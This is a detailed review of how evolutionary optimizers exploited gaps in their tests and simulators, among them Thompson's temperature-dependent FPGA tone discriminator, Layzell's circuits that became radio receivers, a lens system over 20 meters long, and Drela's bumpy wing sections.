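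Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The whole frequency response shifted. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts at 43.0 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts at 23.5 °C. The circuit had no clock, so its only reference for time was the behavior of its components, whose resistance, delay and other properties vary with temperature.

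The tone discriminator worked perfectly over the full 10 °C range that the population had been exposed to. Outside that range, which had never affected the score, it deteriorated gradually. Lehman and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the circuit worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab". Taubes writes of Thompson's circuits in general that they failed if the temperature changed by a few degrees, which is also too strong for this one. Thompson argued that "no more could reasonably be expected of it", but Davidson notes that ordinary microprocessors work from about −20 °C to 80 °C, so a customer could reasonably expect much more.

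Thompson also loaded the whole final population of circuits into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip and scored it there. (Damn Interesting describes a chip only ten cells wide, which would have made this impossible.) The circuit that had been the fittest lost about 7% of its score. Another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its fittest circuit also did worse, but another circuit in the population worked perfectly.

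The circuit was therefore fitted to one patch of silicon, but only loosely. The population included similar circuits that suited other patches, and the original test could not show which of them would work best across different patches. To fix this, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

In the original paper, Thompson only asked what would happen on a second chip. The 1999 analysis reports worse performance on another chip of the same model but gives no figure.

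Follow-up work became difficult when Xilinx discontinued this family of chips and FPGA makers stopped publishing their configuration formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed it on the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA whose format others had reverse-engineered. They first loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. This difference of about 6% is harmless in a design that leaves its gates time to settle.

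An oscillator that they evolved on one chip produced no output on two other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and it returned to normal once the chip had cooled. These failures are more dramatic than Thompson's 7%, but the results are hard to compare because the oscillator was unstable even on its own chip and the population had evolved for only 100 generations. Another team later evolved a tone discriminator on the iCE40, using a set-up that can load more than 130 times as many configurations per second as previous approaches (*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, 2022).

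### A circuit that measured time while idle

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." He believed that the feedback loops produced delayed copies of the input that interfered with the original signal, but the 1999 analysis found something different.

Thompson and Layzell first drew the circuit as an ordinary logic diagram, as if every cell behaved digitally. The diagram had three parts and several feedback loops that broke the digital rules. But in many of the gates, one input could decide the output by itself, just as a 0 at either input of an AND gate makes the output 0. Whenever the input wave went high, a cascade of these gates blocked every loop in the first two parts, and all the gates in those parts settled at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which supplied the output, was a loop that held its last value.

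The high half of the wave lasts 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. The output could change only once the wave fell, and it then reached the correct value within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit was therefore responding to the length of a pulse during which it had been completely inactive. It also responded correctly to a single pulse, although the search had tested it only on continuous tones.

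The two researchers found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed signals from every feedback loop to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. They also built a detector from two of the chip's cells to catch spikes too brief to observe from outside, and it found none in any of the loops.

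Next, they tried to reproduce the circuit's behavior in a digital simulation, but it never appeared, even when they varied the time delays and stray capacitances extensively. A version built from separate small chips, which imitated the gates and delays of the original, did not work either. A search that scored its candidates with a digital simulation like this one would have rejected the circuit.

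Thompson and Layzell also traced the circuit's ancestry back to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. Yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details that should make no difference to the logic, such as which neighbor supplied an input that a cell did not use.

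In the final circuit, the first part starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and its first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation vary with the pulse's length. The other two parts convert that variation into a steady 0 or 5 volts. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to simulate it, but they could not explain how the first part retains information about the pulse's length while nothing in it is switching. Their best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They had ruled out most alternatives, including hidden circuit activity and heat from the chip itself.

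By 2007, Thompson and Layzell had explained all but one step in the chip's operation, but Damn Interesting still told its readers that year that nobody had "the foggiest notion how it worked".

### Failures too rare for a short test

Five seconds of testing per candidate was enough to eliminate the spikes that remained at generation 3,500. But a fault that occurs once an hour would appear in only about one five-second test in 720, and even then a brief spike would hardly affect the average voltage. If every candidate had been tested for an hour, the run would have taken about 28 years.

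Circuits with feedback can also fail in worse ways than an occasional spike. Some run normally for a long time and then suddenly start behaving differently, sometimes permanently, without any change in temperature or power supply. A search based on short tests can't select against this, so it could return such a circuit with a perfect score.

Thompson and Layzell judged the tone discriminator highly unlikely to misbehave in the long term, even without knowing how its timing worked, because the high half of every input wave returns the whole circuit to a fixed logical state. This gives odd behavior little chance to build up from one cycle to the next. However, the fitness function did not favor circuits with this reset, so another circuit with the same score might have lacked it.

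Inman Harvey, who led the Sussex robotics center, asked in Davidson's article who would guarantee a safety-critical component that nobody understands. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher in computer architecture, was less worried, because nobody tests every possibility in an ordinary microprocessor either. Both thought that testing under all likely inputs and conditions would be enough.

Marchal's comparison leaves out the design rules. An ordinary processor gives its gates time to settle, so engineers can infer from the cases they test how it will behave in many they don't. That inference is much weaker for a circuit that depends on an unidentified capacitance. Thompson and Layzell's argument about the reset is valuable because it covers hours of operation that no one had tested.

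### What the missing rules bought

Thompson attributed the circuit's efficiency to the freedom from design rules. He thought it reasonable to claim that it used significantly less silicon than a human design for the same problem. He told Taubes that a person would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or else a clock.

The claim is plausible, but it is an estimate. Thompson does not report a rival design by a human engineer, and he conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". The comparison also depends on the ban on clocks and outside components. He imposed the ban to make the problem hard, but most real products can have a clock.

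The saving may also disappear once the omitted requirements are restored. Davidson points out that the circuit is no longer a cheap, low-power device if it needs a temperature controller to keep it within its 10 °C range. Thompson hoped that a search with broader tests could produce a circuit that works on any chip of its type and keeps most of the efficiency, but he warned that this might not succeed, because no test could expose the candidates to every combination of conditions.

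## Why did evolved oscillators depend on the laboratory around them?

Thompson's tone discriminator was hard to study partly because it was inside a sealed chip, and a probe could reach only the outer pins. Paul Layzell, who later helped to analyze it, built a circuit board on which he could evolve circuits from separate transistors and measure the voltage on any wire. One of his tasks was to evolve an oscillator. Half of the runs succeeded, but some circuits earned high scores by amplifying what were apparently radio signals from nearby computers. These circuits depended on the room and equipment that Layzell used for testing, not on errors in a simulator, because every candidate ran on real hardware.

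### The evolvable motherboard

*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a triangular grid of wires joined by about 1,500 electronic switches. Up to six plug-in boards hold the components, which can be anything from single transistors to whole chips. A string of bits opens and closes the switches. There are enough switches to connect the components in every possible way, which gives about $10^{420}$ configurations. A PC can set up each new circuit in under a millisecond.

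The switches are also components, since a closed switch acts like a resistor of about 50 ohms with a little capacitance (the ability to store charge). Its inner workings are sealed in a chip. In an early test, Layzell used the search to improve a poor hand-made NOT gate. The score tripled in about 470 generations, mainly because the search had connected the transistor to ground through every spare path. Together, these paths gave the circuit the low resistance it needed at that point. An ordinary circuit diagram would show all those switches as a single wire.

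### An oscillator without capacitors

An oscillator produces a voltage that rises and falls at a regular rate without any input signal. In a conventional oscillator, a resistor and a capacitor set the timing. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to make on a chip, so designers usually add them outside it, which adds cost. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to get a precise 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, with no capacitors supplied.

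Each circuit had 5 milliseconds to settle. A converter then turned the frequency of its output into a voltage, and the PC took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart. The fitness function was:

$$F = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz} \\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the average amplitude of the output (the size of its swings), $f$ is its average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The constant $k$ converts frequency into volts, so that the 25 kHz target corresponds to 3 volts. A steady signal at either 20 or 30 kHz would score 2.4 for its frequency. A signal that averaged 25 kHz but varied between 10 and 30 kHz would score only 1, because the ratio $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ lowers the score of an unsteady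 signal.

Layzell added the separate reward for amplitude because his first attempts failed. A loop of digital gates will usually oscillate by itself, but transistors do so only if the voltages and currents around them have precisely the right values, which almost never happens in a random network. If the score rewarded only oscillation, nearly every early circuit would get nothing. Rewarding amplitude gave partial credit for any output, even noise. An oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds its output back into its own input, so this was a sensible first step, but the score did not depend on what the circuit amplified.

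Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, no oscillator evolved on real hardware had previously reached its target.

These successful circuits still depended on the individual transistors. When the experimenters swapped in nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Layzell had noted that the BC109, a common transistor, typically amplifies current about 350 times, but individual BC109s range from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the exact figure can build an amplifier from one BC109 and two resistors, but an amplifier that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external components. The oscillator's score did not reward circuits for tolerating such variation, and a manufacturer who copied the circuit from a diagram could not have relied on its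 frequency.

The experimenters also had trouble explaining the oscillators. Thompson had found that an oscillator evolved in simulation combined two fast oscillations to produce a slow beat, but measurements ruled out that method here. Layzell's circuits did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected. Bird and Layzell think the switches almost certainly play an important role, but the switches were the only part of the motherboard that a probe could not enter.

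### Radio signals from nearby computers

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably, and had apparently become radio receivers. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency.

The amplitude reward favored any circuit that could amplify a faint outside signal, and the PCs in the laboratory constantly gave off such signals. The copper tracks on the motherboard acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 megohms, which drew too little current to wipe out the faint signal they picked up. The transistors then amplified the signal above 10 millivolts, the minimum that the frequency converter could register. The 20 readings covered only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at 25 kHz, so a signal that held steady for that long could score well even if it changed a moment later.

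There is good evidence for the high impedance. When someone brought a hand close to many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose. It stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person touched ground. The circuits were responding to the charge on the person's body, which requires an input that draws almost no current. The evidence that the PCs were the source of the radio signal is less direct. Bird and Layzell introduce the radio explanation with "it seems" and do not report switching the PCs off to see whether the scores fell.

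Layzell had foreseen interference from mains wiring, which in Britain produces a hum at 50 Hz, so the fitness function gave no credit for frequencies up to 60 Hz. This excluded the hum but no other outside signal. He needed a circuit that generated its own signal, but the fitness function had no term for that. Such a term would be hard to write, since a receiver and an oscillator can have the same output. Giving credit for frequency only in signals above 100 millivolts would have excluded these receivers, but the search might then have found a stronger amplifier. Testing the circuits inside a shielded metal box would probably have worked better, but someone would first have had to recognize radio as a risk.

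The receivers' scores were valid only for a 2-millisecond test in one room. The objective also didn't require the circuit to generate the signal itself, but in practice this matters mainly because the test was so narrow. A circuit that relayed a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal would work as well as an oscillator until someone switched off the source or moved the circuit to another building.

### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

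In earlier experiments, the measuring equipment became part of a circuit. After the hand-made NOT gate, Layzell had the search evolve one from scratch with two transistors. The evolved circuit's score was near perfect after about 2,500 generations, although it had no connection to the power supply's ground line and should not have worked without one. Current was reaching ground through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped working. The circuit worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, which confirmed the explanation.

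This NOT gate scored almost the same with other sets of transistors, so unlike the oscillators, it did not depend on the quirks of individual components. Testing it on a second motherboard with the same oscilloscope connected would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering. When the experimenters loaded these circuits onto the motherboard again, they worked whether the iron was on or off. Unplugging the iron had apparently disturbed the supply voltage slightly, which was enough to stop the oscillation.

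The circuit started only if the PC set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suggest that it depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only that order produced. A complete circuit diagram would not have shown the order, because the switches ended up in the same positions either way.

### New sensors

Bird and Layzell were interested in how animals acquire senses that their ancestors lacked, and did not present the radio mainly as a failure. The bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, descend from jaw bones, which descend from parts of fish gills. In a computer simulation, the programmer has to decide in advance which features of the environment can affect a simulated animal and how, and the search can select only from those features. Some of the motherboard's circuits came to respond to radio waves even though nobody had specified radio as an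 input.

They knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensors in this way. In 1958, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with platinum electrodes. Iron threads grew between the electrodes along the paths of strongest current. Pask rewarded useful behavior by supplying more current, which let the threads grow. In about half a day he trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although he had not designed any part to detect sound. Other dishes could detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

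According to Bird and Layzell, evolved circuits can come to depend on their surroundings when the device is physical, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts are sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. An engineer building a reliable oscillator would want to remove the last two properties. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that constraining the search in this way makes circuits easier to understand but gives up the chance of finding new sensors. They compare the evolved circuits to organisms that become efficient specialists in places where conditions hardly vary.

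Their argument about simulation is convincing, but the radio is a weaker example of a useful sensor than Pask's ear. Pask wanted his device to respond to sound and rewarded it for telling two sounds apart, whereas Layzell's circuits picked up radio signals while failing at the task he had set them.

### Testing on several chips at once

Layzell considered three ways to make evolved circuits tolerate a wider range of temperatures. The first was to use only components that temperature does not affect, but the tone discriminator had become sensitive to temperature on a chip built for the normal commercial temperature range. The second was to heat and cool the chip during each test, but chips cannot change temperature enough within a one-second test, and rapid changes would damage their packaging. The third, proposed by Thompson, was to use several chips at different temperatures. Layzell thought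 this was the only practical option, but he worried that it would keep the search from using many of the physical effects that made evolved circuits interesting.

Thompson pursued this approach, partly with Layzell, and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) reports their results on a circuit of this kind. In an experiment described in Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, Thompson took the final population of tone discriminators and evolved it further on five FPGAs kept at the limits of the conditions the circuit was supposed to tolerate, including temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing differences, position on the chip, and nearby electronics. Gordon and Bentley report that "a level of robustness" evolved in four out of five cases, but do not say how much.

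More test cases do not always help a search generalize. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with two other researchers' attempts to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers. When the search tested candidates on only some of the possible inputs, it never found a circuit that worked for all of them, even with a new random selection each generation. Tolerance to temperature may be easier to evolve because a circuit's behavior usually changes gradually with temperature, whereas a circuit that multiplies one pair of numbers correctly can still fail on another.

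Testing five chips at controlled temperatures and voltages is feasible, but each new condition multiplies the number of combinations. In *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) doubted that testing over a complete range of conditions would be practical, especially for space and military equipment, except in simple cases. They also pointed out that a design that works on several chips may still fail on the next.

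### Scoring in simulation and on hardware together

Stoica and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a search that tests circuits both in a simulator and on a real chip. In the combined version, every candidate runs on both, and its score is the average of the two results. In the complementary version, the search randomly picks one of the two for each candidate. A circuit does badly in the simulator if it depends on an effect the simulator leaves out, and badly on the chip if it depends on a simulator error. The circuits that survive should work in both, so engineers can use the simulator to study them under conditions that the search never tested.

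They tried this on an AND gate, using a chip of reconfigurable transistors and a search of 30 candidates over 30 generations. The best circuit evolved in simulation did not work on the chip, although another candidate from the same final generation did. A circuit evolved on the chip failed in simulation. They ran each version of the mixed method five times, and the best six circuits of the final generation responded similarly in simulation and on the chip.

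An AND gate is a very simple test, and there were few mixed runs. The method would probably have rejected Layzell's radio receivers, since a standard circuit simulator does not model nearby PCs. But it would also have penalized his ten successful oscillators, which did not oscillate in simulation either. The search cannot distinguish useful effects from harmful ones when the simulator omits both. Stoica and colleagues accepted the loss of useful effects because they wanted circuits that engineers could analyze. They also began to try rewarding circuits that worked on the chip but failed in the simulator. Preliminary runs produced such circuits, so the scoring can steer a search toward effects that the simulator omits.

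The group later turned to manufacturing. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues complain that researchers had focused on getting the desired response from a circuit and neglected what it would take to put one into use. They write that nobody before them had fabricated a chip with a circuit layout designed by evolution.

### A new circuit for each condition

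Another option is to accept that a circuit works only in narrow conditions and evolve a new one when those conditions change. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) tested this in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, with spacecraft on hot planets such as Venus in mind. They evolved a rectifier, a circuit that passes only half of an alternating signal, at room temperature and then heated the chip to 280 °C with a jet of hot air, which badly degraded the output. They ran the search again at 280 °C and got a circuit with a total error of about 6,000, compared with about 4,500 for the original at room temperature and 100,000 for an average random circuit. They also recovered an amplifier at 245 °C and filters at 230 °C.

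A run on this system could take as little as 20 seconds, but the processor running the search stayed at room temperature. On Venus, the processor would need to be protected from the heat or able to tolerate it. The circuit also has to stop its normal work while the search tests replacements, and Layzell had warned that a system in continuous operation may have no opportunity to stop.

Dependence on a particular chip causes less trouble if the search is run separately for every chip. Gordon and Bentley mention a commercial example in which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted mobile phone filters after manufacture. Each search corrected for the flaws of one filter, so the manufacturer could use cheaper components and discard fewer finished parts. Engineers had already designed the circuit, and the search only tuned it.

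### Later work on real chips

The revival of this research on modern FPGAs has mostly confirmed the old problems. Whitley and colleagues scored their evolved oscillator by counting its pulses for one second, without the term for steadiness that Layzell's fitness function had. The best circuit produced the right number of pulses, but at irregular intervals, and its frequency later varied by as much as 100 Hz. The oscillator also failed on other chips. When they refrigerated the chip to 7 °C, the evolved output did not appear for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up.

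Loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds, and the search could not be sped up by spreading it over several identical chips. For a run as long as Thompson's, with 250,000 candidates, loading alone would take ten days. The faster set-up in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* might reduce that to a couple of hours. But the test tones would still take two weeks, as in Thompson's run, and repeating them under five conditions would take ten weeks. Faster loading therefore helps most with tasks that need only a brief test.

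The most ambitious of these later experiments combined a real chip with a simulated environment. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits on an array of 256 reconfigurable transistors to steer a small wheeled robot toward a visual target. Testing every candidate on the robot would have taken too long, so the chip controlled a simulated robot during the search. The team based the simulation on repeated measurements of the real robot and added realistic noise to its sensors and motors. The finished circuits then controlled the real robot with no loss of performance, even though its camera was deliberately poor.

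Garvie and colleagues also evolved some controllers to work in several areas of the array. This makes it harder for a circuit to depend on one patch of silicon, and requires only one chip. But all areas of a chip share the same power supply and have much the same temperature, so this test is less demanding than Thompson's test on five chips.

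## How do optimizers exploit errors and gaps in a simulator?

Lehman and colleagues report that an evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that outperformed the best published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. The optical calculation was sound, and the design broke none of the written rules. Other searches exploited errors in simulated physics. A better simulator would have stopped those, but it would have made little difference to the lens.

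### A lens with no maximum size

The lens problem came from a friendly competition at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. The organizers asked for four lenses with a combined focal length of 100 mm that would focus light of a single color as sharply as possible. The full problem statement, reprinted in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002), required an ordinary type of glass, spherical surfaces, less than 1% distortion and a minimum thickness of 2 mm. It also included the line "there is no upper limit on the size of the lens".

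The score was the average blur at 0, 10.5 and 15 degrees from straight ahead. A perfect lens would bring parallel rays to a single point, but a real one spreads them over a small spot. To measure the spot, a program traces many rays through the glass, bending each one at every surface by the law of refraction, $n_1 \sin\theta_1 = n_2 \sin\theta_2$.

The eleven best human entries belonged to two families, and the organizers concluded that nobody could do better. Beaulieu and colleagues ran a search that limited each lens to 250 mm, and their best design reduced the blur from 0.0024 to 0.0016 mm. Adding up the distances in their tables gives a length of about 59 cm, compared with 34 cm for the best human entry.

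The 23-meter-long lens system came from a later search. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reports a blur of 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than the 0.00218 mm of the best human entry. This paper and the earlier one give different figures for the best human entry, so their results are hard to compare precisely, but the extra 22 meters don't seem to have made the image any sharper.

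The fault was an omitted requirement. If somebody made the lens, it would focus light more or less as computed. (A ray trace of this kind treats glass as perfectly clear and uniform, which is less safe for 20 meters of it than for two centimeters. But a program that accounted for this might still have returned a lens two meters thick.)

The organizers had evidently thought about size and chosen not to limit it, and the human contestants used that freedom too. The best human entry has a piece of glass about 22 cm thick in a system with a focal length of 10 cm. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) describes the origins of one solution. It does not claim that the solution is practical and points out that the problem didn't require it to be.

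### The lens that no factory could copy

The "factor of two" probably belongs to a different lens by the same team. A client had given experts at INO, a Canadian optics institute, about 40 hours to design a lens for an electronic camera. The specification limited the length to 44 mm and the diameter of each element to 30 mm, which ruled out a giant lens. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues report in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* that the evolved lens focused light into a spot about half the size of the one produced by the experts' lens.

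They then simulated 20 copies of each lens with realistic manufacturing errors, such as a tenth of a millimeter in the thickness of the glass. The evolved lens was better without these errors, but they enlarged its spot by 850% on average, compared with 300% for the experts' lens. Nine in ten copies of the experts' lens would have a spot smaller than 32 micrometers, compared with 63 micrometers for the evolved lens.

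The test conditions were narrow because the search had scored only perfect copies. NASA's ST5 team had guarded against the same problem by scoring each antenna with small random errors added, and Thibault and colleagues suggest doing something similar for lenses. They add that an experienced designer avoids sensitive shapes partly by "personal feeling", which is hard to quantify.

The lens competition also tested designs too narrowly, scoring them at only three field angles. When Thibault and colleagues checked the angles in between, the best human entry was more evenly sharp across the field than one of the team's evolved designs.

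### How lens optimizers handle thickness now

Current programs usually have limits on thickness and shape. Antonov, Tukker and colleagues (2026), in *Lens-Descriptor Guided Evolutionary Algorithm for Optimization of Complex Optical Systems*, start with the full design space $\Theta_0$ and remove a "forbidden region" $\mathcal{H}$ before the search begins:

$$\Theta = \Theta_0 \setminus \mathcal{H}$$

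The forbidden region contains the thicknesses and curvatures that a factory cannot make, such as a surface radius of curvature below 4 mm. The search never scores a design from this region, so it cannot break a manufacturing limit to get a sharper image.

Another approach leaves such designs in the search but makes them score badly. *Constrained optimization of a zoom lens with CMA-ES algorithm* (2025), by researchers at the French company Thales and the research institute Inria, uses an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for each broken limit and adjusts the penalties during the search until the designs comply. An engineer therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how heavily to penalize a millimeter of excess glass relative to blur.

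Both approaches still need someone to think of the limit. Antonov and colleagues, some of whom work at the chip-machine maker ASML, accept that they will miss some. They list things that an optimization cannot reliably include, such as which glasses are available, how much a design will cost and structural constraints unknown at the start. Their program therefore returns many designs for engineers to choose from. For a six-element lens, it found about 14,500 candidates of 636 types in roughly an hour. The best was slightly less sharp than a carefully tuned reference lens, which seems acceptable if engineers gain alternatives for when a supplier runs out of a glass.

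### Atoms in one place and forces that vanish

Lehman and colleagues also describe searches that did exploit bad physics. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow "buckyball" molecule. The physicists supplied a well-tested formula for the forces between the atoms, but the search for the lowest-energy positions put every atom at the same point.

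Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances. The formula evidently failed to represent this when the distance was zero, which would hardly ever occur in ordinary use. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the formula, but the algorithm found a different violation on the next run, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

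In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the gear that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the braking pressure on the drums. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

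The cause was number overflow. A computer stores many numbers in a fixed number of digits, so a number that is too large can roll over to zero, like the mileage counter of an old car. Some controllers braked so violently that the calculated force rolled over, and the simulation then recorded no force and so no stress. The controllers with perfect scores therefore braked just slightly harder than those with the worst scores, and an engineer would have had no reason to try them.

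In both cases, the search found inputs that the simulator's makers had never tried. A design can also affect how accurately the simulator models it. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a program that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out with a force that had no physical source, and the robots moved across the ground by vibrating.

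High speed in a simulation can come from an error in the simulator or a gap in the scoring. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. Many grew tall and gained speed by falling over. The physics was right, since real towers also fall, but the score omitted the requirement to walk. Some of his swimming creatures moved at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the program's errors built up during rapid motion. Sims had to repair the simulator to stop the twitching, but he dealt with the falling by changing the test so that each creature had time to collapse before scoring began.

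### Which fault produced the impossible rocks?

The seismic case in the same collection is harder to classify. Oil companies set off small explosions at the surface and use the echoes from below to estimate how fast sound travels through each part of the ground, which reveals the layers of rock. A search for the layout that best matched the echoes produced candidates with very high scores, but an expert rejected them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with the slightest experience would accept.

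Schoenauer and Sebag's *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* describes two ways to score a candidate underground layout. The first simulates the sound waves in full and compares the result with the recording. The second, called semblance, uses the recorded echoes to build several images of the same spot underground. If the assumed sound speeds are correct, the reflections line up horizontally across those images. Geologists understood semblance well and considered it more robust, and it was about ten times faster to compute.

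The experimenters tested semblance on artificial recordings made from a known layout. Some absurd layouts, such as those with a slow layer between two very fast ones, scored better than the true layout.

This case is closer to simulator error than to an omitted requirement. A correct layout makes the reflections line up, but so do some wrong ones, and the quick-to-compute score did not separate them. The company needed the layout to be correct, and an expert's sense of what looks normal is a way of checking this. It had no separate need for the rocks to look sensible. Lehman and colleagues use the case as an example of missing expert knowledge, which would make it an omitted requirement. That is true of the scoring, because nothing in it ruled out such sandwiches.

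The fix supports this explanation. The team alternated between five to ten generations using semblance and two to five using the full wave simulation. The absurd layouts disappeared, although nobody had written a rule against them. The full simulation alone had also avoided the problem in coarse tests, but it was too slow for realistic ones. After 200 hours of computing, the best results from the alternating method had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three quarters of the area.

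### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

Lehman and colleagues collected these stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in the field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They conclude that such surprises are common. That may be right, but a collection of the most striking stories cannot show how often such failures happen, because it leaves out the searches that went as planned.

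Many failures are also never published, which creates a bias in the other direction. Researchers normally fix the bug, run the search again and publish only the final result. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying practitioners, which would give a better estimate of how often these failures occur.

The accounts come from the people who did the work, which is good evidence that the events took place, but the details are less reliable. For example, all four designers of the giant lens helped write the collection, but the factor of two does not match their own figures.

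### A bump for every test

Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at MIT, studied the problem more systematically in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998). He used a computer to try to improve the wing section he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft.

The objective was to minimize drag at a fixed lift coefficient, which measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed. An aircraft needs a higher coefficient when it flies slowly. Daedalus was to operate between about 1.0 and 1.5, and Drela first optimized for 1.25 alone. The program changed the shape by adding waves to the surface:

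$$\Delta n(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k \, \frac{1}{k} \sin\!\left(\frac{k \pi s}{s_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta n$ is how far the surface moves in or out at position $s$, and $s_{\text{side}}$ is the length of that side of the wing section. The search adjusts the amplitudes $G_k$. A larger $K$ allows shorter waves and therefore finer details.

With no limits on the shape, the optimizer soon made the wing section impossibly thin. After several attempts, Drela found workable constraints on thickness, edge angles and the wing's tendency to pitch. The optimizer then reduced drag by 13% at the tested lift coefficient of 1.25. But as he gave it more waves for shaping the section, drag improved only over an ever narrower range around 1.25, and the wing became worse overall than the original.

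On a slow wing, the smooth flow near the surface detaches, becomes turbulent and then reattaches, enclosing a thin pocket of air called a separation bubble. The mixing causes drag. The program had raised a small bump that filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower values, the air separated from the bump itself and formed an even larger bubble. At higher values, the flow became turbulent too early, which increased friction and caused a stall.

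Drela tried more test points, with heavier weights on the higher coefficients. For two points, the objective became

$$F = \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_D\big|_{C_L = 1.0} + \tfrac{2}{3}\, C_D\big|_{C_L = 1.5}$$

where $C_D$ is the drag coefficient and $C_L$ the lift coefficient. The program responded with a second bump.

| Lift coefficients tested | Bumps | Result compared with the original wing |
|---|---|---|
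| 1.25 | 1 | 13% less drag there, but worse in practice |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 2 | Good near both points, with a clear penalty away from them; still worse in practice |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 6 | Slightly better over the lower part of the range, with smaller penalties between points |

Drela called the six-bump wing "rather silly" and doubted that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen it. He also noted that its hollows and strongly curved rear edge would be hard to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft, a problem that more test points would not have fixed.

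Drela found a similar pattern on a wing section for much faster flight, at 0.74 times the speed of sound. The first attempt reduced drag by 40% but left too little depth for the wing's main structure, because he had constrained the thickness at only one place. A better structural constraint gave a 37% reduction. The program had shaped the upper surface so that the air slowed gradually, without the shock wave that had caused much of the drag. But at lower speeds, the new shape produced a strong shock wave and considerably more drag than the original. Using four test speeds gave an attractive improvement over most of the range, although small bumps remained and the rear edge was rather thin.

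A simulator may test a design under only a narrow range of conditions. Drela's drag figures were right for the conditions he entered, and he stresses that the program solved the stated problem correctly. Thompson's tone discriminator worked only near the temperatures at which he had tested it, but the real chip did vary a little during the run, whereas the lift coefficient in Drela's simulation was exactly 1.25 every time.

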